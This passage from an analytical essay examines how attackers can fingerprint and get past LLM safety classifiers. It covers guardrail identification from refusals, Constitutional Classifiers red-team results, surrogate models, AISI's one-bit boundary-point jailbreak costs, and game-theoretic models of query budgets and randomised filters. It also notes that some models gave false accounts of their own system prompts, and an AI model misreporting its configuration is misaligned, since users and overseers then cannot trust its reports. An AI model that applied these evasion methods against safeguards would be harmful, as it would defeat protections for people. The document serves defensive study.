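Many developers use a ready-made classifier, or guardrail, instead of building one. Meta's LlamaGuard3, for instance, was downloaded over 335,000 times in March 2025. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether an outsider could identify a service's guardrail from the service's refusals alone.

Different guardrails make different mistakes. For each of four open-source guardrails, Yang and colleagues prepared 50 prompts that it would wrongly flag as unsafe but others should pass. If a service refused these prompts about as often as the guardrail itself did, the service was probably using that guardrail or something derived from it.

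They tested this on services they had built from Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, with ten different guardrails or none. They identified the four candidates correctly every time, whether the guardrail checked the input or the output. In a further test, they were also right about all 36 services, which combined different input and output guardrails. Two guardrails that another developer had trained from the original LlamaGuard matched it closely.

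An attacker who identifies a service's guardrail can, if it is open source, download it and study it privately with full access to its weights, even though the service never meant to reveal it. The result doesn't extend to classifiers that a company has built and kept private. Yang and colleagues call that a harder problem and leave it for later work, along with filters based on fixed rules.

### Anthropic's public test

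Anthropic has repeatedly invited outsiders to attack a private classifier of this kind. Its Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, which in that test meant a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

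Anthropic then ran a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that the company considered borderline.

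The participants could see the replies and refusals, but not the classifiers. They also had an automatic grader, which checked whether each answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker would have no such grader and might have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so participants could keep using anything they learned about the defence. In normal use, the company could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the classifiers, and updated the classifiers.

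The programmer Simon Willison criticised the goal of the earlier test on his blog, arguing that a jailbreak that worked for only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. The public test partly supports this, since all 339 participants in Anthropic's count got past the first question. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because an attacker can reuse it, but someone who wants only a single answer doesn't need one.

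### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Anthropic's system. The first checks questions and replies separately. The second, the exchange classifier, checks each reply together with its question, which makes coded language easier to recognise. The third uses a low-compute classifier to select exchanges for a more compute-intensive one to check. The fourth replaces the low-compute classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activations.

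They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This partly addresses Willison's objection.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
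| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the evidence for greater security is weaker than the fourth column suggests because the counts are small. If the newest version were as vulnerable as the oldest, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%, assuming the queries are independent. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments to participants between versions.

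Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the newest version after more than 1,700 hours of testing. Participants in the paid testing hadn't found one for the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside that programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, later showed that an automated attack needed only one bit of information per query to defeat the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in November 2025, the month before Anthropic began trying the newest version on real traffic. When testers fail to find a universal jailbreak, the result therefore depends on who they were and what methods they used, as well as on the classifier.

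The newest design may also make timing harder to hide. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. If that check causes a noticeable delay, a user could learn that a message looked suspicious even when the service answered it. Anthropic could prevent this by sending every exchange to the second classifier, but the system would then cost roughly 18 times as much to run, because that classifier accounts for nearly all of the expense. Adding a delay to every reply would be cheaper, though customers might not like it.

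### Surrogates

An attacker who can't see a classifier may be able to study something similar. He can train a surrogate to imitate the service, or use an existing open model and hope that attacks on it will also work on the target.

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, took the first approach with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They trained a small open model on each service's responses and report that it matched the service's rules at a rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in API fees. The rate comes from a multiple-choice test of ethical values, so it doesn't show how closely the imitations match the services' classifiers. An imitation could give the same answers as ChatGPT on that test and still block different prompts.

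Other results in the paper suggest that the surrogate is a looser copy of ChatGPT. On one set of jailbreak prompts, an independent safety model gave ChatGPT's responses an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the surrogate's 0.201, about eight times as high. The surrogate also learns to imitate ChatGPT's refusals regardless of whether they come from a classifier or the model, so an attacker who studies the surrogate can't tell which layer he is learning about.

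Luo and Han tested the second approach using five attacks that other researchers had developed with access to the internals of open models. They sent these attacks to several targets, with a limit of 15 queries for each of 100 harmful requests.

| Target | Success rate of the five attacks | Success rate of the plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, an early open-weight model | 91–100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 8–16% | 7% |
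| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2–44% | 5% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, one attack succeeded 44% of the time. Of the other four, three did worse than asking directly and one did no better. An attacker with a surrogate therefore has some guesses to try, but still has to query the real service to find out whether any of them are right. These figures are for older models and may not hold for current ones.

A surrogate is more useful the more closely it resembles the target. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise providers not to release models closely related to their classifiers, either as open weights or as separate moderation services that anyone can query. They also suggest training classifiers on private data, to give the classifiers less in common with anything an attacker can download.

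### Announcements

Providers also publish details of their defences. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newest Constitutional Classifier began as Claude Haiku 4.5, and that the final score for a suspicious exchange weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. They also quote OpenAI's description of its two-tier system for biology, which begins with a "fast, topical classifier model". An attacker who has read all this knows how the defences fit together, as designers should assume under Kerckhoffs's principle, but can't compute the score for any message without the probe, the classifier and the model's activations.

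System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, often describe safeguards. Other documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, set out what a company wants its models to do. An attacker can learn from such a policy which requests the model is supposed to refuse. But the policy can't list the cases where the model fails to follow it, and a jailbreak depends on those cases.

A provider's announcement about its configuration may be out of date, incomplete or wrong. Outsiders can check some claims. If a provider announces that it blocks certain biology questions, a user can send a few and see whether they are blocked. But if it announces that staff review conversations a week later, the user gets the same replies whether or not this is true. As with the hidden monitoring in Conitzer's example, the announcement alone gives attackers no reason to believe that the reviews happen.

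A model's account of its own system prompt has the same weakness. The user sees only the model's answer, which may not match the actual prompt. The 11 models that named the wrong developer gave accounts that were at least partly false.

### Updating on a refusal

An attacker can combine announcements and observations by giving each possible configuration a prior probability and revising it as evidence arrives. For two configurations $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $e$, Bayes' rule is

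$$\frac{P(c_1 \mid e)}{P(c_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid c_1)}{P(e \mid c_2)}.$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. If a provider would publish the same statement under either configuration, the fraction is 1 and the statement is not evidence for either. An announcement is evidence only to the extent that the provider would be less likely to make it if it were false, perhaps because an inspector or a court might find out.

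In one test by Yang and colleagues, a service with LlamaGuard3 refused 66% of the prompts they had prepared for that guardrail, while a service with another guardrail, WildGuard, refused 4% of the same prompts. Suppose an attacker is sure that a service uses one of these two guardrails, and initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it is LlamaGuard3 and an 80% chance that it is WildGuard. He then sends one of the prompts.

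| Response | Chance of this response | LlamaGuard3 afterwards | WildGuard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 16.4% | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| Answered | 83.6% | 8.1% | 91.9% |

For a refusal, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.132 for LlamaGuard3 and 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for WildGuard. LlamaGuard3's share of the total is 80.5%. This result relies heavily on the attacker's assumption that the service uses one of these two classifiers. If it uses a private classifier instead, he has given that possibility a probability of zero, and no number of refusals will raise it.

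If the attacker is right about the two candidates, this one query can change his best response. Suppose he has one attack that always beats LlamaGuard3 and another that always beats WildGuard. Neither works on the other guardrail, and he can make only one attempt. Without the query, he uses the WildGuard attack and succeeds 80% of the time. With it, he uses the LlamaGuard3 attack after a refusal and the WildGuard attack after an answer, and succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.66 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.90. An attacker who could see the guardrail would always succeed, so the query closes half the gap in success rate between the simultaneous game and the sequential one.

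## Query budgets and the cost of learning a defence

An attacker's query budget is the number of queries he can send before money, time or enforcement stops him. After one query he still has to guess most of the defence, but most attackers can send many more. An attacker with a budget of one is in the simultaneous game, because his only query is his attack. As his budget grows, he comes closer to the position of the follower in the sequential game, who sees the defence before moving.

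### Trying one filter after another

Suppose the provider with eight filters draws one at random and leaves it in place. If the attacker's first attempt fails, he can rule out the one filter that leaves that family of attacks open. Seven filters remain, so his second attempt has a 1 in 7 chance. His chance of having succeeded by then is

$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{7} = \tfrac{2}{8},$$

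and after $k$ different attempts it is $k/8$. One attempt gives him what he would get in the simultaneous game, and eight give him the certainty of the sequential one. In between, $k$ attempts close $(k-1)/7$ of the gap.

A failed attempt therefore also gives the attacker a little information, since it rules out one filter. Three yes-or-no answers would identify the filter among the eight if each answer halved the possibilities. A harmless message could do this if four of the filters wrongly blocked it and the other four let it through. Yang and colleagues used similar prompts to identify guardrails.

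| Queries he can send | Chance of success with attempts only | Chance of success with halving queries, then one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 3 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | Certain |
| 8 | Certain | Certain |

The difference grows with the number of possible filters. With $2^{20}$ filters (about a million), 20 halving queries would identify the right one, while attempts alone would take about half a million on average. The first attempt would almost certainly fail, so its result would provide only about 0.00002 bits of information, compared with one bit from a halving query.

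Repeated attempts also make deterrence harder. Suppose a jailbreak is worth 10 to the attacker and each attempt costs him 2. If he can try only once, he stays away because he expects to lose 0.75 (10/8 − 2 = −0.75). If the filter stays in place and he can keep trying until he gets through, he needs 4.5 attempts on average, so he expects to spend 9 to gain 10. To deter him, the provider has to make each attempt cost more than 10/4.5, or about 2.22, compared with more than 1.25 for an attacker with a single try. After five failures, he has more reason to continue than when he started, because only three families are left.

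### Finding a gap without mapping the defence

In the eight-filter game, finding the open family also identifies the filter, but real defences have many features that an attacker never needs to learn. Suppose instead that each of the eight families is as likely to be open as closed, independently of the others. There are then 256 possible configurations, and an attacker needs eight queries to identify the right one but just under two, on average, to find a family that works. If the second query succeeds, 64 configurations are still possible, but the attack works against all of them, so the attacker does as well as someone who knows the whole configuration.

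Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, proved a result of this kind for spam filters and similar detectors. Their spammer has an ideal message, which the filter blocks, and an ordinary message, which it passes. He wants to get a message through while changing the ideal one as little as possible, and he will accept up to $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum change. He can test a message by sending it to a dummy account on the same email system and checking whether it arrives.

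The theorem covers filters for which either the blocked messages or the permitted ones form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its members. If the attacker measures the change to a message as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, the number of queries he needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, whereas mapping the whole boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many. To illustrate the two kinds of growth, $100^2$ is 10,000 and $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$.

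Part of the saving comes from binary search. If the spammer knows that a certain kind of change will work somewhere between 1 and 1,024 edits, seven queries are enough to get within 10% of the smallest number. The rest comes from not caring about most of the boundary. Let $C'$ be the set of configurations that fit all the answers so far, and $B(c)$ the set of attacks that are good enough against configuration $c$. The attacker can stop querying once

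$$\bigcap_{c \in C'} B(c) \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, once a single attack is good enough against every configuration still possible. He may be a long way from knowing which one he faces.

Nelson and colleagues assume a filter that never changes and always gives the same answer to the same message. They also assume that the spammer knows which features the filter measures and can send anything he likes. Nobody has reason to expect a classifier built from a language model to have a convex boundary, so the theorem doesn't predict how many queries a jailbreak will take. It does show that a defence can be far easier to beat than to reconstruct. (They also ignore secrecy on the attacker's side, and note that a search starting from the message he really wants to send makes his aim easy to guess.)

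### Watching patrols

Game theorists have studied limited observation mostly in security games. In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012), the attacker starts with a belief about the defender's mixed strategy, updates it after each observation, and then attacks the target that looks best. In the paper's experiments, the defender did significantly better when she accounted for the attacker's limited knowledge.

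She had to know how many observations he would make, though. An, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, let the attacker decide this as he goes. Each observation costs him $\lambda$, perhaps because it delays the attack or risks his arrest. The price stays the same, but each new observation changes his belief less than the ones before, so at some point looking again isn't worth it. If he initially considers all mixtures of the defender's $n$ pure strategies equally likely, he attacks at once when he has made more than

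$$\frac{M}{\lambda} - n - 1$$

observations, where $M$ is the largest difference, over all targets, between what he gains from an unguarded target and what he gets from a guarded one. With $M = 20$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and five pure strategies, he never makes more than 45. He often stops much sooner, since this is only an upper limit. In simulated games, defenders who planned for his stopping rule did best, those who assumed a fixed number of observations came next, and those who assumed he knew everything did worst.

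*Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) argues that in zero-sum games it is often not worth the trouble to plan for the exact number of observations an attacker has. The paper compares a defender who plans for an attacker with exactly $k$ observations to a "lazy" defender who always plans for an attacker with perfect knowledge. In both cases the attacker has $k$ observations and treats the frequencies he has seen as the true probabilities.

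The lazy defender has a guarantee. Her strategy already limits the damage from the best-informed attacker, and in a zero-sum game an attacker who misjudges the odds can only do as well or worse. All she loses is the extra payoff she could have had by exploiting his ignorance. If she has $m$ guards who can each cover at most $d$ targets, and payoffs run from −1 to 1, this loss is of order $\sqrt{\ln(mdk)/k}$. The proof gives an explicit limit:

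$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk+1)}{k}} + \frac{2}{mdk+1}.$$

| Targets she can cover at once ($md$) | Most she can lose when $k$ = 100 | Most she can lose when $k$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.080 |

At 100 observations the limit is more than a fifth of the payoff range, which is a weak guarantee. At 10,000 it is 3 or 4% of the range, and the number of guards hardly affects it. The actual loss may be much smaller. Blum and colleagues also construct games in which the loss is at least about $0.16/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 at 100 observations and 0.0016 at 10,000.

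The result doesn't help when the defender can cover many targets and the attacker has seen very little. Suppose there are 300 equally valuable targets, and the defender can cover three at once and gains 1 if she catches the attacker and nothing otherwise. If she plans for an attacker with perfect knowledge, she spreads her guards evenly and catches him 1% of the time. If he makes only two observations, she can instead pick six targets and choose at random among four patrol plans. Each plan covers three of the six, each of the six is in exactly two plans, and any two plans together miss at least one. After his two observations, at least one of the six therefore looks unguarded to him, and he attacks it. The proof assumes that he prefers these six when other targets look equally unguarded. She guards the target he attacks half the time, so her expected gain is 0.5 instead of 0.01.

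This trick quickly becomes impractical as the attacker makes more observations. It needs $2md$ to be at least $\binom{2k}{k}$, so against an attacker with ten observations the defender would have to cover more than 92,000 targets at once. The trick is far from workable against a jailbreaker who can send thousands of queries.

### Mixed commitments outside zero-sum games

The guarantee for lazy defenders also fails when the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed. Blum and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets that matter.

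| | Defender, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded | Attacker, if guarded | Attacker, if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The defender would much rather the attacker chose target 1. Her best public commitment is to guard each target half the time. The attacker is then indifferent, and by the usual convention he attacks target 1, so she averages 0.5. But if he estimates the odds from an odd number of days, he will find that she guarded one target less often than the other, and it is equally likely to be either. He therefore attacks target 2 half the time. She averages −0.5 when he does, so her overall average falls to 0. This happens for any odd number of days, however large.

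She can fix this by guarding target 1 slightly less than half the time. Given enough observations, he will almost certainly notice and attack it, and she gets nearly 0.5. (Blum and colleagues shift the odds the other way, apparently by mistake, since that would send him to target 2.)

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, prove that the problem is general in games where the leader has two pure strategies and the follower has any number. If her best commitment is mixed, and her payoff jumps when the probabilities move slightly past it, then beyond some number of observations she does worse than she would under perfect observation, and the shortfall doesn't vanish as observations accumulate. This is because the optimal mixture lies exactly where the follower would switch his response, so even a tiny error in his estimate can make him switch. With only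 a few observations she may do better than under perfect observation, because some of his mistakes can favour her.

This problem doesn't arise when the leader commits to a pure strategy, because the follower sees the same move every time and can't misjudge the odds. It also doesn't arise in zero-sum games, where the leader's payoff has no jump and the follower's mistakes can only help the leader. In one of the paper's zero-sum examples, the leader gets 0.5 against a follower with perfect knowledge and 0.75 against one who has seen a single move.

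For other games, Muthukumar and Sahai recommend shifting the defender's commitment slightly, so that the response she wants is clearly the attacker's best one. She can move back towards the ideal mixture as he sees more of her play, and her loss from the adjustment shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. In their simulations of random security games with five targets, the adjusted commitments did better on average than the originals, even with very many observations.

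*Pure or Unstable* shows more generally that if payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. A commitment is unstable if the follower has another equally good response that would leave the leader worse off. When payoffs vary widely, the leader's loss from that other response is also unlikely to be tiny.

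The provider that ran its safeguard three-quarters of the time had an unstable commitment. An attacker who knew those odds exactly was indifferent between attacking and staying away. He stayed away, and the provider lost 2.25, but it would have lost 10.25 if he had attacked. Suppose instead that he has seen whether the safeguard was on or off on each of 100 past days, and takes the frequency he saw as the true odds. He attacks if the safeguard was on for fewer than 75 of those days.

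| How often the safeguard runs | Average loss if he knows the odds | Average loss if he has seen 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.25 | 5.82 |
| 80% | 2.40 | 3.03 |
| 85% | 2.55 | 2.57 |
| Always | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With the supposedly optimal odds, the attacker attacks about 45% of the time, and the provider would have done better to leave the safeguard on all the time. Running it 85% of the time costs slightly more when all goes well but almost eliminates these mistaken attacks. A provider that relies on deterrence therefore shouldn't cut back a safeguard so far that attackers are nearly indifferent between attacking and not.

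### Many draws or one

In these models of limited observation, the attacker sees independent draws from the defender's mixed strategy and then attacks a fresh draw. The usual jailbreaker instead chooses each query based on earlier answers, all of which come from the same configuration he attacks.

In the eight-filter game, someone who watched the provider change filters at random every day for 10,000 days would learn that it uses each filter an eighth of the time, but his next single attempt would still fail seven times in eight. A jailbreaker who faces one fixed filter gets through within eight attempts without learning anything about these odds. The lazy defender's uniform mixture is the right choice against the watcher. Blum and colleagues' guarantee applies to that case but doesn't limit what the jailbreaker can achieve.

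With more observations, the watcher's situation comes closer to a Stackelberg game in which he knows the defender's mixed strategy, while the jailbreaker's comes closer to one in which he knows the configuration, or at least enough about it to choose his best response. So randomising once, before the attacks begin, only delays the jailbreaker.

Xu and colleagues' model of leaks comes closer to the jailbreak attacker's situation, because their attacker learns something about the random draw of guard positions and strikes before the defender can move her guards. Nelson and colleagues' spammer is closer still, since he probes one fixed filter and adapts as he goes. But their model takes the filter as given instead of having a defender choose it with his search in mind.

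The patrol models fit better when an attacker wants to know how often a provider takes an action, such as investigating suspicious accounts. Other users' reports of being suspended are then somewhat like independent observations, though users who broke the rules without being suspended may be less likely to say so.

### Paying to look

Each query costs something, and in theory even a tiny cost of observation can matter a great deal. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies rivals, such as lobbying groups, who spend effort to win a prize. One rival moves first, and the other can pay to see how much effort the first one made.

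Suppose that, however the follower plays, the leader has a single best level of effort. The follower can work out what it is, so he has no reason to pay to see it. The leader knows he won't look and that her choice can't influence him, so she chooses as she would if both moved at once. Her advantage from moving first disappears, however small the cost of looking.

In games with a finite number of options, the leader can restore the value of commitment by mixing, or choosing at random between her options. Suppose the follower in Bagwell's game can see the leader's choice perfectly but has to pay 0.01 to look. If she always played S, he would play S without looking, and she could switch to C and get 6. The only equilibrium in pure strategies has both playing C, which gives her 4. But in another equilibrium she plays C 1% of the time and he looks half the time. Looking gains him 1 if she has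 played C, so on average it is worth exactly the 0.01 he pays. If she plays C, she gets 6 when he doesn't look and 4 when he does. That averages 5, the same as she gets from S, so she keeps the full value of commitment. Morgan and Várdy's lobbyists can't restore it this way, because the leader would always prefer her single best effort to any mixture.

Noise can also restore the value of commitment. In Morgan and Várdy's "tournament", the follower can pay to see a result that depends on both the leader's effort and luck. A long jumper, for example, can see how far a rival has jumped but not how hard she tried. He can predict her effort but not the distance, so he will pay a small enough price to see it, and her commitment keeps its value. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, commitment also regains its value if the players are not fully rational, because the follower then has reason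 to check whether the leader erred. In quantal response, a standard model of this, people usually choose the better option but sometimes err, and err less often when the mistake would be more serious.

Jailbreaking mostly resembles the tournament. An attacker may be able to predict that a provider will train the best classifier it can, but he can't deduce which messages that classifier will wrongly let through. The provider can't either, or it would have fixed those errors. The attacker can find out by querying, and each query shows him whether one message gets through.

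Morgan and Várdy's follower can also act without looking. A jailbreaker can't really do that, because every attempt shows him whether it worked, so he gets some information without paying anything beyond the cost of the attack. Where the provider has randomised, he has good reason to buy more. If a jailbreak is worth 10 and attempts are free, an attacker limited to one attempt at the eight filters would pay up to 8.75 to learn which filter is running, since knowing raises his expected gain from 1.25 to 10.

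The conditions do hold for some parts of a defence stack. The number of people a provider employs to review conversations is a matter of effort, and outsiders would find it hard to check but might guess it from what the provider stands to gain. A provider that hired extra reviewers to deter attackers might find that no attackers had checked. The argument supports the same conclusion as Conitzer's hidden monitoring, although here attackers could look and choose not to. It is weaker against attackers who don't reason this carefully, who may well be the majority.

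### What probing cost in practice

In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published figures for the cost of probing two deployed classifiers. The figures come from an automated attack by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, which received at most one bit of information from each query. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack produced jailbreaks that also worked on harmful questions it hadn't used in the search.

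| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 660,000 | about 800,000 |
| Cost | about $330 | about $210 |
| Cost per query | 0.05 cents | 0.026 cents |
| Average score on unseen harmful questions | 25.5%, or 68% with basic extra prompting | 75.6% |
| Average best score in 50 attempts per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with basic extra prompting | 94.3% |

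The scores measure how much specific technical detail the answers contained. On Anthropic's system, the score without the attack was zero.

The 660,000 answers contain at most 82,500 bytes of information. A classifier with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two billion bytes, so the attack can't have reconstructed a classifier of that size. It found a good response while learning very little else about the defence, as we would expect from Nelson and colleagues' theory.

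At these prices, money hardly limits the number of queries. In An, Brown and colleagues' model, an attacker makes at most as many observations as the stakes divided by the price of each, which is two million for stakes of $1,000 and a price of 0.05 cents. Observations in their model are draws from a mixed strategy, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it is far more than either attack needs. How long an attack takes depends on how fast the service lets the attacker send queries.

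| Rate | 660,000 queries | 800,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 18 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 per second | 7.6 days | 9.3 days |
| 1 per minute | 458 days | 556 days |
| 100 per day | 18 years | 22 years |

A program with ordinary API access could plausibly manage one of the first two rates, but someone typing into a chat window could not, and the defence would probably change long before they finished.

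The dollar figures also leave out most of the work. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI has withheld some details and the attack strings to keep the attack from spreading. It also needed a separate jailbreak for the model behind the classifier, though it describes these as much easier to find. Most of this work only has to be done once, however. A group that has developed such an attack can reuse it for a few hundred dollars, at least until the provider finds a way to stop it. Both companies have since introduced measures against this attack.

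AISI says that its work on OpenAI's classifier used accounts exempt from enforcement such as bans, and that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. The $210 therefore covers the queries but not the replacement accounts that an outsider would also have to buy. If the classifier flagged half of the 800,000 queries and the provider closed an account after five flags, the outsider would need 80,000 accounts. Even at $1 each, they would cost nearly 400 times as much as the queries.

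## Random sampling and randomised defences

The spammer in Nelson and colleagues' work could expect the filter to treat the same message the same way every time. A jailbreaker usually can't rely on this, because a language model's output is partly random. A model may refuse a prompt nine times and answer it on the tenth, so each refusal is less informative and the attacker has a reason to try the same prompt again.

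### How a model samples its reply

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often less likely tokens come up. Suppose a reply can start with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and scores 4, and one that begins an answer and scores 0. The model begins an answer 1.8% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 0.03% of the time at 0.5. At 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so one unlikely draw at the start can turn a refusal into an answer.

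Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models. Each model received each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that start the random-number generator). Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one verdict over the 20 runs. At temperature 1 alone, the figure was 13–24%. At temperature 0 it was still 5–12%, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judging model. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm nearly always got the same verdict.

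### When the draw is made

A provider can also randomise its defences, for example by choosing among filters at random. What an attacker can learn then depends on when the provider makes the random choice.

If the provider with eight filters picks one at random at deployment, everyone faces the same filter, so attackers can pool what they learn and a published jailbreak works for anyone. If it picks one for each user, an attacker can still find the gap in the filter he is assigned, but a jailbreak he publishes will work for only one user in eight. If it picks one for every query, he can't use what he learns about a filter, because his next query will probably go through a different one. He can learn only how often each filter comes up.

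Suppose an attacker has two accounts, and the provider closes each after four failed attempts.

| When the provider draws a filter | Chance that he gets through |
|---|---|
| Once, at deployment | Certain |
| Once for each account | 75% |
| For every query | 66% |

If a provider uses one filter for everyone, an attacker with two accounts can try four families of attack from the first and the other four from the second. If each account has its own filter, he has an even chance of success on each. A provider could also draw a filter for each session, but an attacker who can stay in a session as long as he likes still faces a fixed filter.

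### A fresh draw for every query

When the provider draws a filter for every query, each query is a separate simultaneous game. The attacker can't rule anything out after a failure, so each attempt has the same 1 in 8 chance, and his chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^k.$$

| Attempts | Fixed filter | Fresh filter for each query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
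| 4 | 50% | 41% |
| 8 | Certain | 66% |
| 16 | Certain | 88% |
| 23 | Certain | 95.4% |

Redrawing the filter raises the average number of attempts the attacker needs from 4.5 to eight. This is less than double, but he can never be certain of success within a given number of attempts.

Fresh draws also lower the cost per attempt needed to deter an attacker who can keep trying, by the same factor. If a jailbreak is worth 10 to him, that cost falls from 2.22 to 1.25, because each attempt is worth 10/8 on average, however many have failed.

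The provider also has to choose each filter equally often. If it used one filter 30% of the time, an attacker who had noticed could keep using the attack that gets past that filter and would have a 94% chance of succeeding within eight attempts.

### When a refusal proves little

Many services combine a fixed defence with a model that samples each reply at random. Suppose again that the filter is fixed, but an attack from the open family succeeds only 20% of the time because the model behind the filter usually refuses. Attacks from the other seven families always fail.

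Before his first attempt, the attacker gives each family a 12.5% chance of being the open one. If he tries one and fails, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.125 \times 0.8}{0.125 \times 0.8 + 0.875 \times 1} \approx 10.3\%.$$

Without the sampling, that failure would have ruled the family out. With it, the probability of each of the other seven rises only from 12.5% to 12.8%. He should still try a different family next, but he would have to fail 12 times with the same family before its probability fell below 1%. If he cycles through all eight, he needs 108 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

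The attacker can, however, identify the filter from one success, since only the open family can succeed. After that he needs five attempts on average for each further answer. At temperature 0 he would learn more from each refusal, but repeating the same prompt would be pointless. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes the general point that repeated attempts count as different only if the prompt varies or the target or its defence behaves randomly.

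### Why average safety misleads

A provider might report that its model gives a harmful reply to 1% of harmful requests. But an attacker who can retry needs only one such reply. If each reply to his request has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, he has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts.

Two models with the same average success rate per attempt can still differ widely after repeated attempts. Suppose one model gives a harmful reply to any request 1% of the time, while another always answers one request in 100 and never answers the rest. Both average 1% on a single attempt. After 100 independent attempts per request, the first model has answered about 63% of the requests and the second 1%. If attempts are independent, retrying helps the attacker most, for a given average, when every request has the same chance of success.

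### Safe on average or safe every time

The safety theorems for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC differ in how they treat a defender that replies at random. Write $r(y_A, y_D)$ for the defender's score when it gives reply $y_D$ to prompt $y_A$, and $\pi_D^*$ for its equilibrium policy. Liu and colleagues state their theorem for Self-RedTeam as if each prompt had one reply. For a defender that samples, Wen and colleagues interpret it as a statement about the average:

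$$\mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D^*(\cdot \mid y_A)}\left[r(y_A, y_D)\right] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } y_A.$$

Their own theorem, for MAGIC, covers every reply in the policy's support, meaning every reply with a probability above zero:

$$r(y_A, y_D) \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } \pi_D^*(y_D \mid y_A) > 0.$$

| | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Zero-sum | Need not be zero-sum |
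| Equilibrium | Nash | Subgame-perfect, so the defender replies optimally to every prompt |
| Safe option | Refusing always scores 0 | Every prompt has some reply that scores 0 or more |
| Further assumption | Unsafe replies score −1 and safe ones 0 or more | Every prompt has a reply with the highest possible score |

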